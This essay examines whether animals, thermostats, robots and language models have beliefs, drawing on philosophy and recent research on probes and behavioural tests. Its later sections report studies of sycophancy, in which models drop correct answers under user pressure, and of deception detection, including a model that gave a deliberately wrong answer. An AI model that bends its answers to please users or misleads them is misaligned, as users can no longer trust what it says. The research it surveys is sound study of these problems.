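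To have a reusable concept of "or", a parrot would need to make the same connection about things other than the location of food. Mody has used a suitable test with children, showing them that blocks A and B together made a machine work, that C and D together did too, and that A alone did not. Children aged three and over tended to choose B to make the machine work, while those aged two and a half chose B, C and D equally often. If a parrot that had passed the test with cups also passed this one the first time, it would show that its reasoning by elimination was not limited to locating food. It might still be using probabilities, though, this time about causes.

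Deduction also differs from graded expectation in giving certainty. The cup tests provide little evidence of such certainty, because they compare a certain nut only with a one-half chance of one. A nine-in-ten chance would be a better comparison. If a parrot still strongly preferred the certain cup, certainty would seem to matter to it in a way that a slightly higher probability does not. In Hanus and Call's study, the chimpanzees' choices depended only on the ratio of the two probabilities, with no special effect of certainty.

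Pepperberg wrote for Lafeber that the data cannot prove that Griffin fully understands "or" and "not". He may still have beliefs without fully understanding them. His choice between a sure nut and a possible Skittle is some evidence of the flexible use of information that Starzak and Newen look for. Those who think that belief requires a language of thought need stronger evidence, because Griffin could choose the same cups by using a mental map with probabilities.

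## What the arguments about animals imply for artificial systems

Rescorla's explanation of Chrysippus's dog came from robotics. If a map with probabilities is enough for a dog to believe that its quarry took the third path, a robot that navigates by the same method should also have beliefs. Most of the arguments about animals carry over to machines in this way, though people who accept an account's conclusions about dogs may be much less willing to accept its conclusions about robot vacuum cleaners.

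### McCarthy's thermostat

Computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a thermostat can have beliefs. He described one that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature and on when it is a degree below. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too hot, too cold or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He did not ascribe to it beliefs about unrelated subjects, such as who won the battle of Waterloo, or about its own beliefs. The thermostat also need not understand the concept "too cold", because that phrase belongs to our language.

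John McCarthy argued that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes the philosopher John Searle, who called this his favourite in "the literature of exaggerated claims" for computers. McCarthy admitted that he was partly trying to provoke people, and that nobody needs to mention beliefs to understand a thermostat. He chose it because such a simple device makes clear what ascribing beliefs involves.

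He thought these ascriptions were useful if they helped people understand, predict or repair a machine. When his own house became too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve, which had kept a controller from turning off the hot water. The benefit is greater with complicated programs. Even someone with a program's complete code often cannot observe its state at a given moment, and simulating it may be far too slow, so it can be quicker to ask what the program wrongly believes.

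McCarthy also said that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The thermostat does badly by this standard. If we say that a woman believes her room is too cold, we can expect her to fetch a jumper, shut the window or complain, but if we say the same of a thermostat, we can expect only a signal to the furnace.

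His conditions for ascribing beliefs well are more demanding than the example suggests. A machine's beliefs should be as consistent as possible, include some of their own obvious consequences, and not change too rapidly. They should explain its behaviour as an attempt to reach its goals. Anything it asserts should be among its beliefs, unless we are ascribing to it a goal that involves lying. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need, so we ascribe none to a stone. A thermostat meets most of these conditions easily because it has so few beliefs. They are much harder for a language model to meet, because it makes assertions about almost everything.

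### A robot with a map

A robot vacuum cleaner that learns its way round a flat is a better candidate for belief than a thermostat. Suppose it builds a map as it bumps into things, then uses the map both to cover the floor and to get back to its charger. If someone moves the sofa, the map is wrong until the robot corrects it. The robot has a state that can misrepresent the flat, changes with the evidence and serves more than one purpose. A honeybee also uses its information about nectar in two ways, so anyone who credits the bee with a belief needs a reason to deny that the robot has one.

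One possible reason is that programmers planned both of the robot's uses for its map, whereas Starzak and Newen look especially for *new* uses of learned information. Suppose the robot learned that its brush jams on the hall rug and later took a longer route to the charger to avoid the rug. If nobody had programmed that detour, the robot would have combined two separately learned facts for a new purpose, and its state would be more belief-like.

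Aquinas attributed the order in a clock's movements to its maker, as he attributed the order in an arrow's flight to the archer. This explanation fits a thermostat well, since its designer decided in advance how it would respond to each reading. It fits a robot that builds its own map less well. It is even harder to say whose reasoning produced a language model's answer, because the developers did not write the answer and the people whose writing the model learned from never considered the question.

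### Speech as evidence

Descartes claimed that a machine could not give a meaningful answer to whatever people say in its presence, "as the dullest of men can do" (quoted in Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Language models now appear to do this. Descartes inferred that animals have no thoughts from the fact that they never declare any, and someone who reasons as he did might conclude that language models have thoughts.

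Fluent speech is weaker evidence of belief in a language model than in a person. Developers train the model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text, then train it further to give responses that people rate highly. The training text expresses the beliefs of the people who wrote it, so a model could learn to produce sentences that sound like statements of belief without having any beliefs.

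Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a child is nine times as likely to say "the milk is in the fridge" if she believes it as if she does not. Her saying it is then good evidence that she believes it. But a model trained on many sentences about ice will probably produce "ice floats" whether or not it believes that ice floats. If the probability is, say, 95 per cent with the belief and 90 per cent without it, the sentence raises the odds that the model has the belief by a factor of only about 1.06.

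Learning how developers train the model is therefore an undermining defeater, like seeing the stone come out of the rattling box. It removes much of the support that fluent speech would otherwise give to the claim that the model has beliefs, but it does not show that the claim is false.

A jay cannot say what it believes, but it has never read a description of how believers behave, so nobody can explain its choices as an imitation of one. Unlike a language model, it also shares ancestors with us, which makes it somewhat more likely that similar behaviour has similar causes. Under Morgan's canon, researchers first try to explain an animal's behaviour by association. The corresponding explanation for a language model's behaviour is that it is repeating or rearranging what people have written.

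Language models memorise some passages but, as Millière and Buckner point out, they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. They therefore do more than Blockhead, a machine imagined by Ned Block that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a giant database of possible exchanges. A sceptic can still argue that language models do well only on tasks similar to those in their training data. This is a serious possibility, since rewording a task can make a model fail at it. But it is a claim about how widely a model can use its information, and researchers have to test it for each ability.

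Language models can now act as well as talk. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe agents built on them that divide a programming job into stages, write code across several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Because these agents use tools, we can compare what they say with what they do. According to Barcan Marcus, if a patient says her food is poisoned but eats it, we have reason to doubt that she believes it. Similarly, if an agent reports that a file is missing and then tries to open it, the report did not guide its action, whereas creating the file would fit the report. The agent may also have learned this routine from human examples, but it could not have learned from them whether the file is missing from this particular computer.

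### What each position implies

Few of the philosophers in the table discussed all three machines, so most entries apply their requirements to cases they did not consider.

| Position on animals | Thermostat | Robot with a learned map | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquinas: animals judge by instinct, humans by reason | No judgment; its order comes from its maker | No judgment, though nobody drew the map | No judgment, though nobody wrote its answers |
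| Davidson: belief requires language and a grasp of truth | No belief | No belief | Belief only if it grasps that it could be wrong about a world it shares with other speakers |
| Marcus: human belief involves understanding what one is committed to | No human belief | No human belief | Human belief only if it understands the commitments it states |
| Millikan: simple states both describe and direct | One such state, at most | Something closer to belief if the map serves many goals | Something closer to belief, since the same information can serve many requests |
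| Starzak and Newen: beliefs are flexible and have structure | No belief | Slightly belief-like | More belief-like, if it has wants for the information to combine with |
| *The Lower Bounds of Belief*: beliefs have language-like structure and change as human beliefs do | No belief | Probably no belief, since a map is not like a sentence | Unsettled, since sentences can come from states that are not like sentences |
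| Dennett: belief is whatever makes behaviour predictable in a certain way | Belief in a very thin sense | Belief, with more to predict | Belief, whatever is inside |
| Schwitzgebel: to believe is to fit a pattern of acting, thinking and feeling | Almost no fit | A slight fit | A good fit in speech, and a doubtful one in feeling |

Davidson held that belief requires language, but he did not hold that producing sentences is enough. His triangulation also needs two creatures that respond to the same object and to each other. A language model that has only ever received text has never seen an object, such as a cat, together with someone else. A model with a camera, whose user corrects it when it misidentifies the cat, comes closer to meeting this condition.

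Malcolm's dog runs to the tree and barks but cannot say where the cat is. On Schwitzgebel's account, a language model is nearly the opposite case, because it can generate plenty of text about where cats go but, in an ordinary conversation, has no way to go and look for one.

### Whether language models represent the world

Before asking whether a language model believes anything, one can ask whether anything inside it represents the world. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from different theories of mental representation:

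- The system's internal states carry information about the world.
- These states affect what the system does.
- The system reasons with them in ways that resemble everyday human reasoning.
- The relations between the states mirror the relations between the things they represent.
- The states arose through a process of selection.

They argue that language models meet all five conditions, citing studies of the models' internal workings, though they acknowledge that some results count against this claim. They also accept that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to a degree, but they think the case for language models is much stronger because the models meet the conditions more fully.

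The last condition comes from theories like Millikan's. Natural selection works on random mutations, whereas training adjusts a model in the direction that reduces its errors. Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason for this difference to matter. A harder problem is that the first stage of training rewards predicting words correctly, so perhaps a model's states represent only words. They answer that representing the world can be a good way to predict words, as understanding physics would help someone guess the next line of a physics textbook. This is plausible, but the link to the world is less direct than it is for a hen's food call, which has survived because chicks found actual food.

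Some philosophers have held that thought needs the senses, which would exclude any system that receives only text. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, quotes Aquinas's statement that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses. The objection does not apply to dogs, which can see and smell. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised this objection against language models by imagining a highly intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When one islander describes a catapult she has invented, the octopus cannot know what she is talking about, because it has never seen anything on land.

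Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what the octopus could represent. They suggest it might form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They also note that text about cats exists because of cats, so a causal chain connects cats to the model. The objection does not apply in the same way to newer models that process images as well as text.

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, has a more practical worry. He points out in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that a simple chatbot, even if it has information about pots, cannot go over to a particular pot, look inside and report whether it is full of water. Checking of this kind is part of what he calls, after Wittgenstein, the human "language game of truth".

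Shanahan does not rule out beliefs in language models, though people often treat him as if he did. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he said he was not claiming that such systems could *never* warrant talk of belief. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) holds that such talk becomes more legitimate as agents gain ways to consult the external world. In a 2024 clarification, he added that he meant only to warn people how differently these systems work from humans, not to take a metaphysical position. An agent that can run a test and read the result already has one of the abilities he worried was missing, though only for the things its tools can reach.

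### Whether they have stable beliefs to act on

A system might represent the world without using its representations in a way that amounts to believing. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether language models have robust dispositions to act. They mention three features of agents that complicate the question: a user sets the agent's goals, the agent begins each session without memories of earlier ones, and its behaviour comes from several layers of training and instruction that may not form a single set of goals.

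The first two features seem less damaging than the third. An employee can carry out someone else's plan and still have many beliefs about how to do it. A person with severe amnesia can believe that it is raining and take an umbrella, even if she forgets the rain by evening. But if an agent's apparent goals conflict from one moment to the next, it is hard to say what its information is guiding it towards, and therefore what it believes.

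Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs, because a small change in the wording of a question can greatly change what a model does. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, similarly argues that if a user can reverse a model's apparent beliefs by telling it to act as a villain, those apparent beliefs are better described as predictions about what a character would say. McCarthy's requirement that beliefs not change too rapidly would also count against treating them as beliefs.

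One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. This would explain differences between conversations but not reversals within one. Another reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and does not always say what it believes. Actors also say false things when they play villains, and we do not conclude that they have changed their minds. But the comparison works only if something in the model still represents how things are while it plays the part. This reply needs evidence of such a representation from a source other than the model's statements, because otherwise it could be used to excuse any inconsistency.

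A related objection is that beliefs must respond to evidence. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if the believer can revise it. After training, the values that store what a language model has learned stay fixed during ordinary use. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can still adjust to what it reads within a conversation. They suggest it might have passing beliefs that respond to evidence, though its stored information would not count as belief on Helton's view. A dog differs because what it learns about the cat today can change what it does next week.

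### Belief by default, quasi-belief or no belief

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) hold that we may ascribe metaphysically undemanding mental states, such as belief, desire and knowledge, to language models unless we have good reason not to. They compare this to the way people ascribe beliefs to animals without supposing that those beliefs are exactly like ours. They urge more caution about metaphysically demanding states such as conscious experience.

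Grzankowski and colleagues consider two ways of arguing against ascribing beliefs to language models. One is to point to the models' failures. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's, the tutor should doubt that she understands arithmetic. The same might be true of a model that fails when a question changes slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model can fail for reasons other than a lack of understanding. Language models have often miscounted the letters in a word because they process text in chunks rather than letter by letter, which makes the mistake more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Researchers make the same allowance for a dog that fails the mirror test, but in both cases they should be able to show that performance improves once they remove the obstacle.

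The other way is to point to how a model came to behave as it does. Grzankowski and colleagues deny that this is decisive against belief, and they are right that a system's origin does not by itself settle whether it has beliefs. But origin does bear on their default. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad as saying that if we had corresponded with a pen-pal for a lifetime, it would be arbitrary to deny it a mind just because it was a machine. We would have reason to reconsider, however, if we found out that the pen-pal had learned to write from billions of other people's sentences. The letters would then be weaker evidence of a mind, and we would want another kind of evidence.

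*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) is more cautious about the default but reaches a similar position. It contrasts "deep" mental concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, with "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which depend on this much less. It rejects the view that a mechanical account of a language model makes all talk of belief redundant. It also finds a weakness in the view that such talk is only make-believe, as when readers discuss what a character in a novel wants. Role-play usually requires someone to play the role, so the comparison leaves open what the performer is. The paper suggests that it may be right to ascribe belief-like states to language models in a limited way, since such states can vary in degree and along several dimensions. Starzak and Newen treat animals similarly. On this approach, a model could combine information more widely than a jay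 does, even if that information guides its actions less stably.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs", a term that lets us discuss these states without first settling whether they are beliefs. In the passages Congdon quotes, a system quasi-believes something if its behaviour allows us to interpret the system as believing it. Dennett and other interpretivists say that this is what belief is, but Chalmers offers it only as a definition of "quasi-belief".

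To call a chick's state a proto-belief is to say that it lacks some feature of full belief. The term "quasi-belief" leaves this open, so a person's ordinary beliefs are normally quasi-beliefs too. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them, because we can interpret it as believing that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon complains that the term therefore fails to separate today's models from ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. The complaint is fair if the aim is a theory of what the models are like. But the term is still useful for predicting what a model will do, which was one of McCarthy's reasons for talking about a program's beliefs.

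*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) considers cases in which a model's text refers to something new, so the reference cannot simply come from its training text. The paper argues that beliefs, desires and intentions explain this behaviour more easily than the details of the model's mechanism do. It concludes that anyone who gives interpretivism some credence should also give some credence to the view that language models have beliefs. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* instead objects that interpretivism ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. Which conclusion we draw depends on whether we are more confident in interpretivism or in the judgement that these systems have no beliefs. We face a similar choice with Dennett's thermostat.

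Other sceptics deny that language models have beliefs on any account of belief. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words need certain intentions behind them to have meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions. This conclusion is about words, so it would not rule out wordless beliefs like those a dog might have, although it would be odd for a system to have beliefs without intentions. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that such a system contains no beliefs because nothing happens inside it except digital electronics. But a physical explanation and one that mentions beliefs can both be correct, as in Melis and Monsó's example of a woman catching a ball. Anyone who accepts this for the woman but not for a machine has to explain why the two cases differ.

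Millière and Buckner identify a similar mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. People make it when they infer that a language model only predicts words because its developers first trained it to predict words. This inference ignores the later training and confuses the task that shaped a system with everything the system can do. The same reasoning would imply that a jay only reproduces, because natural selection favoured jays that reproduced.

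### Lessons from the history of animal psychology

An essay in the magazine Asterisk compares the study of language models today with the study of animals in the mid-twentieth century. In 1882 George Romanes, a friend of Darwin's, wrote of scorpions that attempted suicide and foxes that sought revenge. A horse called Clever Hans later seemed able to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, until an investigation showed that he was reading the questioner's face and posture. Behaviourists reacted to this kind of credulity by banning mental states from their explanations. According to the essay, this went too far and made complex behaviour harder to notice and to explain.

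The essay warns that researchers could make the same mistake with language models if they refuse in advance to use any psychological terms. It also recommends fitting the test to the subject. Gibbons ignored tools on the ground, because their hands are suited to swinging from branches rather than picking things up, but used the tools when researchers hung them from a branch. Some earlier language models failed word problems but solved them when users added "Let's think step by step" to the question, which gave the models room to write out intermediate steps.

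There are good reasons not to rely too much on the comparison. Psychologists underestimated crows and octopuses, but language models have a completely different origin, so that mistake does not make it likely that people underestimate them too. According to the essay itself, the danger of another Clever Hans may be greater with these models, because developers optimise them to please users and they readily pick up on what a user expects. Hans gave right answers because of cues that his questioners did not know they were giving. A user who expects to find a conscious companion may also give cues unknowingly in the way she words her questions.

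It can also be hard to tell whether a change to a test has removed an obstacle or supplied the answer. Hanging up the tool gave the gibbon no hint about how to use it. Similarly, an instruction to work step by step doesn't reveal how to solve a particular problem, but a prompt with several worked examples may reveal a good deal. With both animals and models, researchers can reduce the risk of confusing the two by having people who do not know the right answer give the test, and by checking whether the subject still succeeds without the hints.

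### Belief, consciousness and moral status

Many people move straight from thinking that a chatbot has a mind to thinking that it is conscious. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. The arguments above for ascribing beliefs to language models don't justify this step, because they are about what information a system carries and how it uses it, and a system might do all of that without feeling anything. *Three frameworks* notes that comparative psychologists already treat the two questions separately. For example, they speak of "episodic-like" memory in scrub jays to study what the birds remember without claiming that the birds relive it.

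A model's statements about its own consciousness do not help much either. *AI and World Models* treats a chatbot's denial of consciousness as accurate. But human writing contains many statements about what machines lack as well as many descriptions of inner life, so training on it can explain a denial as well as it can explain a claim to be conscious.

Searle's view seems to link belief to consciousness more directly, since he held that only something conscious can have genuine mental content. If he was right, a language model with real beliefs would have to be conscious. But then flexible behaviour and internal maps would no longer be enough to show that it has beliefs, because we would first need evidence that it is conscious.

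Moral status raises the further question of whether anything can go well or badly for the system. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an important theory on which frustrating a creature's desires harms it, and add that more may be necessary, such as consciousness. Belief matters on this theory mainly because it usually comes with desire. But McCarthy's thermostat has a goal as well as beliefs, and nobody thinks that opening a window on a cold day wrongs it. A language model's goals may be far more complex, but complexity alone does not show that reaching them matters to the model.

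## Tests for belief in language models

Researchers can test a language model for beliefs in two ways. They can ascribe a belief to the model and see whether this predicts what it does in new situations, which is the kind of evidence that matters on Dennett's account. They can also look inside the model for a state that carries the belief and helps to produce its answers. Researchers can read every number a language model computes, whereas they have to study a dog mostly through its behaviour. But they know much less about what, if anything, the model wants than about what a dog wants.

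### Predicting decisions from a single number

Given a person's goals, one belief can determine several decisions. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a patient has kidney disease. She should screen the patient if her instructions set the cut-off for screening at 20 per cent, but not if they set it at 33 per cent. She should accept a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, because on average it gains 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points. If the gain were only two points, she should refuse the bet, because on average it would lose 0.1 points.

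Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models' answers fit together in this way. They used three kinds of cases, with 500 of each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and decided whether to recommend screening for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and decided whether to vote someone out. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and made decisions that depended on which of two groups would score higher.

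For each case, a model answered 16 questions, three about how likely something was and thirteen that required a decision. One of the thirteen included no decision rule. The other twelve used four cut-offs between 5 and 33.3 per cent, each expressed in three equivalent ways: as a probability, as the relative seriousness of two kinds of mistake, and as a bet.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that all 16 of the model's answers to a case depended on a single number between 0 and 1, its degree of belief. They required the model to become steadily more likely to screen, vote or bet as this number rose, because without some such restriction one number could encode any behaviour. They estimated the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

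Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They took pairs of cases in which a model had answered differently and scored the predictions by how often they ranked the two correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the scores were between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The weaker models' answers were much less predictable. For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula to two kinds of case and applied it to the third. Using two numbers per case instead of one made almost no difference.

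Asking for a probability also worked well. For the best models, that one answer gave over 90 per cent of the predictive success that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. It worked less well for the weaker models, which often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than they required for the equivalent decision worded differently.

In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. This somewhat supports the idea that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict answers that followed another, so these agents would have much in common.

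Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A short program that computes a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure, then compares it with whatever cut-off the user sets, would score perfectly on the kidney cases. The language models also handle werewolves and surveys, and Starzak and Newen would count that breadth in favour of their having beliefs. But the experiment concerns opinions that a model forms on the spot about a particular case, so it doesn't show that the model has lasting beliefs that it brings to every conversation.

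### When both goals and beliefs are uncertain

Most of Smolin and Wilder's questions told the model what to aim for. Without such instructions, beliefs are much harder to infer from behaviour, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. We can often infer any one of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions from the other two. We can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. But we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, and many combinations of the two would explain the same action.

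In one example from Smith and colleagues, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help him make a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. If the model gives a wrong letter, it may be trying to mislead him, or it may not know the right answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues doubt that it meant to deceive him, because a deceiver would have hidden that aim. They suggest that it was trying both to refuse and to follow the demand for a single letter.

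A model's speech is also hard to distinguish from its actions. In an ordinary conversation, a model only produces text, so if two of its statements conflict, there is no action to show which one it believes. This limits Smolin and Wilder's results too, because the model "accepts" a bet by choosing an option in a list, and nobody wins or loses anything. Smith and colleagues think agents that can use tools may provide better evidence.

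Testing is also difficult because a prompt may change what a model believes as well as what it says. Smith and colleagues instructed Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They did not have this difficulty when the instructions told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. In other role-plays, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly once it was told that it could stop. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about what it was. If they are right, a researcher who assumed that Gemini still knew its identity would mistake an honest error for a lie. But the evidence is modest, because the word "pretend" also implies that the pretence can end.

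### How a probe works

The alternative to relying on behaviour is to look for beliefs inside the model. As a model processes a sentence, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, which it changes in a series of steps called layers. A probe is a separate and usually very simple program that researchers train to read something off these numbers. To look for beliefs, they would typically proceed as follows:

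1. Collect sentences whose truth is settled, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and label each one true or false.
2. Feed each sentence to the model and record its numbers for the last word at one layer.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the numbers alone. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "true" if the total is high enough.
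4. Test the probe on new sentences.

If each list contained only two numbers, two true sentences might give (3, 1) and (2, 4), and two false ones (−2, 1) and (−3, 4). A probe that checks only whether the first number is positive would classify all four sentences correctly. Researchers would say that the model has a "direction of truth", with true sentences at one end and false ones at the other. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, so a probe has many more ways to separate the sentences.

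The probe's input is the model's numbers, not the sentences, so if it succeeds, those numbers must carry some information that distinguishes the true sentences from the false ones. That information might not be about truth, because the true sentences in such a collection are also widely accepted, and a probe that detected wide acceptance would do just as well. The model also might not use the information, just as a tree's rings record its age without affecting how it grows.

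### Four conditions for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a state inside a model should meet before we treat it as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to be right most of the time about things the model has had ample opportunity to learn. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to Davidson's view that we can interpret other people only if we assume that most of their beliefs are true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to meet the condition, but the probes had not detected truth in general. The sentences they used contained no negations, and when Herrmann and Levinstein added ones such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per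 cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

Coherence requires the state to give consistent results for sentences that mean the same thing or are logically related. If a model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. Collin Burns and colleagues looked for beliefs mainly by searching for this consistency, without telling their program which sentences were true. But Herrmann and Levinstein found that the results changed when they reworded sentences using negation. They also point out that many properties besides truth are roughly coherent. For example, if most people in the West believe a sentence, they generally reject its negation.

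The uniformity condition requires the same kind of state to work across different subjects. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction representing truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein regard as weak evidence against uniformity. They admit that they include the condition partly for practical reasons, because researchers could not easily read beliefs that a model stored differently for each subject. This makes it a questionable requirement for belief itself. If a jay's brain stored places differently from kinds of food, we wouldn't conclude that the jay had no beliefs.

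Use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by changing the numbers that encode the state. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was using the state. If its advice stays the same, the state fails the test. Marks and Tegmark could change whether a model treated a statement as true or false by altering its state along the supposed direction of truth, which is good evidence of use in one narrow task. Broader tests are harder because we can't say what effect a belief should have without knowing the model's goals. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, true beliefs would help a model that aims to deceive as well as one that aims to be honest.

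### Behaviour or inner states

Herrmann and Levinstein favour looking inside models because the usual ways of discovering people's beliefs work badly on models. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Goldstein and Levinstein also stress that evidence from models' behaviour is limited, while access to their inner workings is perfect. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this argument somewhat, since the strongest models answered questions about imaginary bets much as people would if they had steady beliefs and wanted to win.

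In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers should start with behaviour in many different settings. Their main worry is that a probe may be unable to distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating an idea as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. For example, a barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent. Her acceptance guides what she says and has to fit with the rest of her case, so it could meet many of the conditions for belief. But she adopted it because of her job rather than the evidence, and she may drop it when she goes home. To find out whether she believes it, we would have to observe her outside court and vary the evidence and the stakes.

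They also warn that researchers may look for the wrong concept. In studies of a model trained on the board game Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers classified squares as black or white, or as belonging to the current player or the opponent. A probe may therefore fail because the model represents the matter in a way the researchers have not thought of.

Friedman and Duede prefer work like an experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues. The researchers asked models about topics such as a ban on single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as between single-use and reusable cutlery. The models then debated the topic, faced attempts at persuasion or read about it. Afterwards, both their stated views and their choices had shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that we can describe this result without mentioning belief. Such a description is convenient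 for predicting what a model will do, but it leaves open whether the model believed anything.

Behaviour may be unable to settle some questions. A model that keeps up a lie or a role might behave in every conversation just as a sincere one would. A probe could in principle show that the model still represents the truth, and we would need that independent evidence to compare it with an actor playing a villain. Researchers could also use a probe to study acceptance, by making the consequences of a mistake worse while keeping the evidence the same, and checking whether the inner state changes. If it did, it would be more like the barrister's acceptance than like belief. Friedman and Duede think that designing the right sentences for such a test would be a research project in itself, but this is a difficulty with current methods and doesn't show that probes can never do it.

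Starting with behaviour is reasonable, since researchers need to know what a belief would do before they can recognise one inside a model. Smolin and Wilder see behavioural tests and the study of a model's internals as complementary, largely for this reason. Researchers combined the two methods in a similar way when they traced rats' use of landmarks and of fixed routines to different parts of the brain.

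### Evidence and pressure

If a model has beliefs, they should change in response to evidence. But many models also change their answers when a user merely disagrees, a tendency known as sycophancy. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4 to 11 per cent of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34 per cent when users insisted on something false. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) placed models in four-agent discussions of moral questions. When all the other agents disagreed with them, less capable models gave in 91.5 per cent of the time and more capable ones 41.5 per cent.

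These figures suggest that many of the models' answers did not express settled beliefs. But someone else's opinion can be evidence. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) put pressure on models with messages such as "I am 100% sure" and "As an expert in this field, I can confirm". A person might reasonably change her mind because an expert disagreed with her. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore separates messages that only express disagreement from those that supply relevant information. As its title indicates, trying to make models less sycophantic can also make them worse at responding to evidence.

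Models can also respond badly to evidence when nobody is pressuring them. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that irrelevant information made models less confident and less accurate. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models a series of facts that supported or weakened an earlier conclusion. Nearly all accepted supporting facts more readily than opposing ones. Several correctly identified a fact as weakening the conclusion but did not revise the conclusion. The gazelle at the waterhole, by contrast, responds to a reason without recognising it as one.

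*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) varied evidence and pressure independently. In one of its 36 scenarios, the question is whether a patient should receive antibiotics. The model may get a relevant medical fact, a request from someone who wants a particular answer, both or neither. When the fact is missing, the model instead gets a remark that leans towards the same answer but has no bearing on the question. When the pressure is missing, the same person appears but does not favour either answer.

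The main experiment used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B. Each model gave a probability, chose to support a statement, oppose it or remain uncertain, and recommended an action. The table shows the results for the choices and recommendations. A score of 1 means the answer always moved in the direction the evidence or pressure favoured, −1 means it always moved the other way, and 0 means no overall movement.

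| Model and type of answer | Effect of evidence | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, judgement of the statement | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Qwen, recommended action | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Llama, judgement of the statement | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Llama, recommended action | 0.07 | −0.02 |

Evidence affected Qwen's judgements more than pressure did, but only pressure had a clear effect on the actions it recommended. If beliefs guide action, this is a reason to doubt that its judgements expressed beliefs. Or it may have believed what it said and recommended what the other person wanted in order to please them. We can't tell which without knowing its goals.

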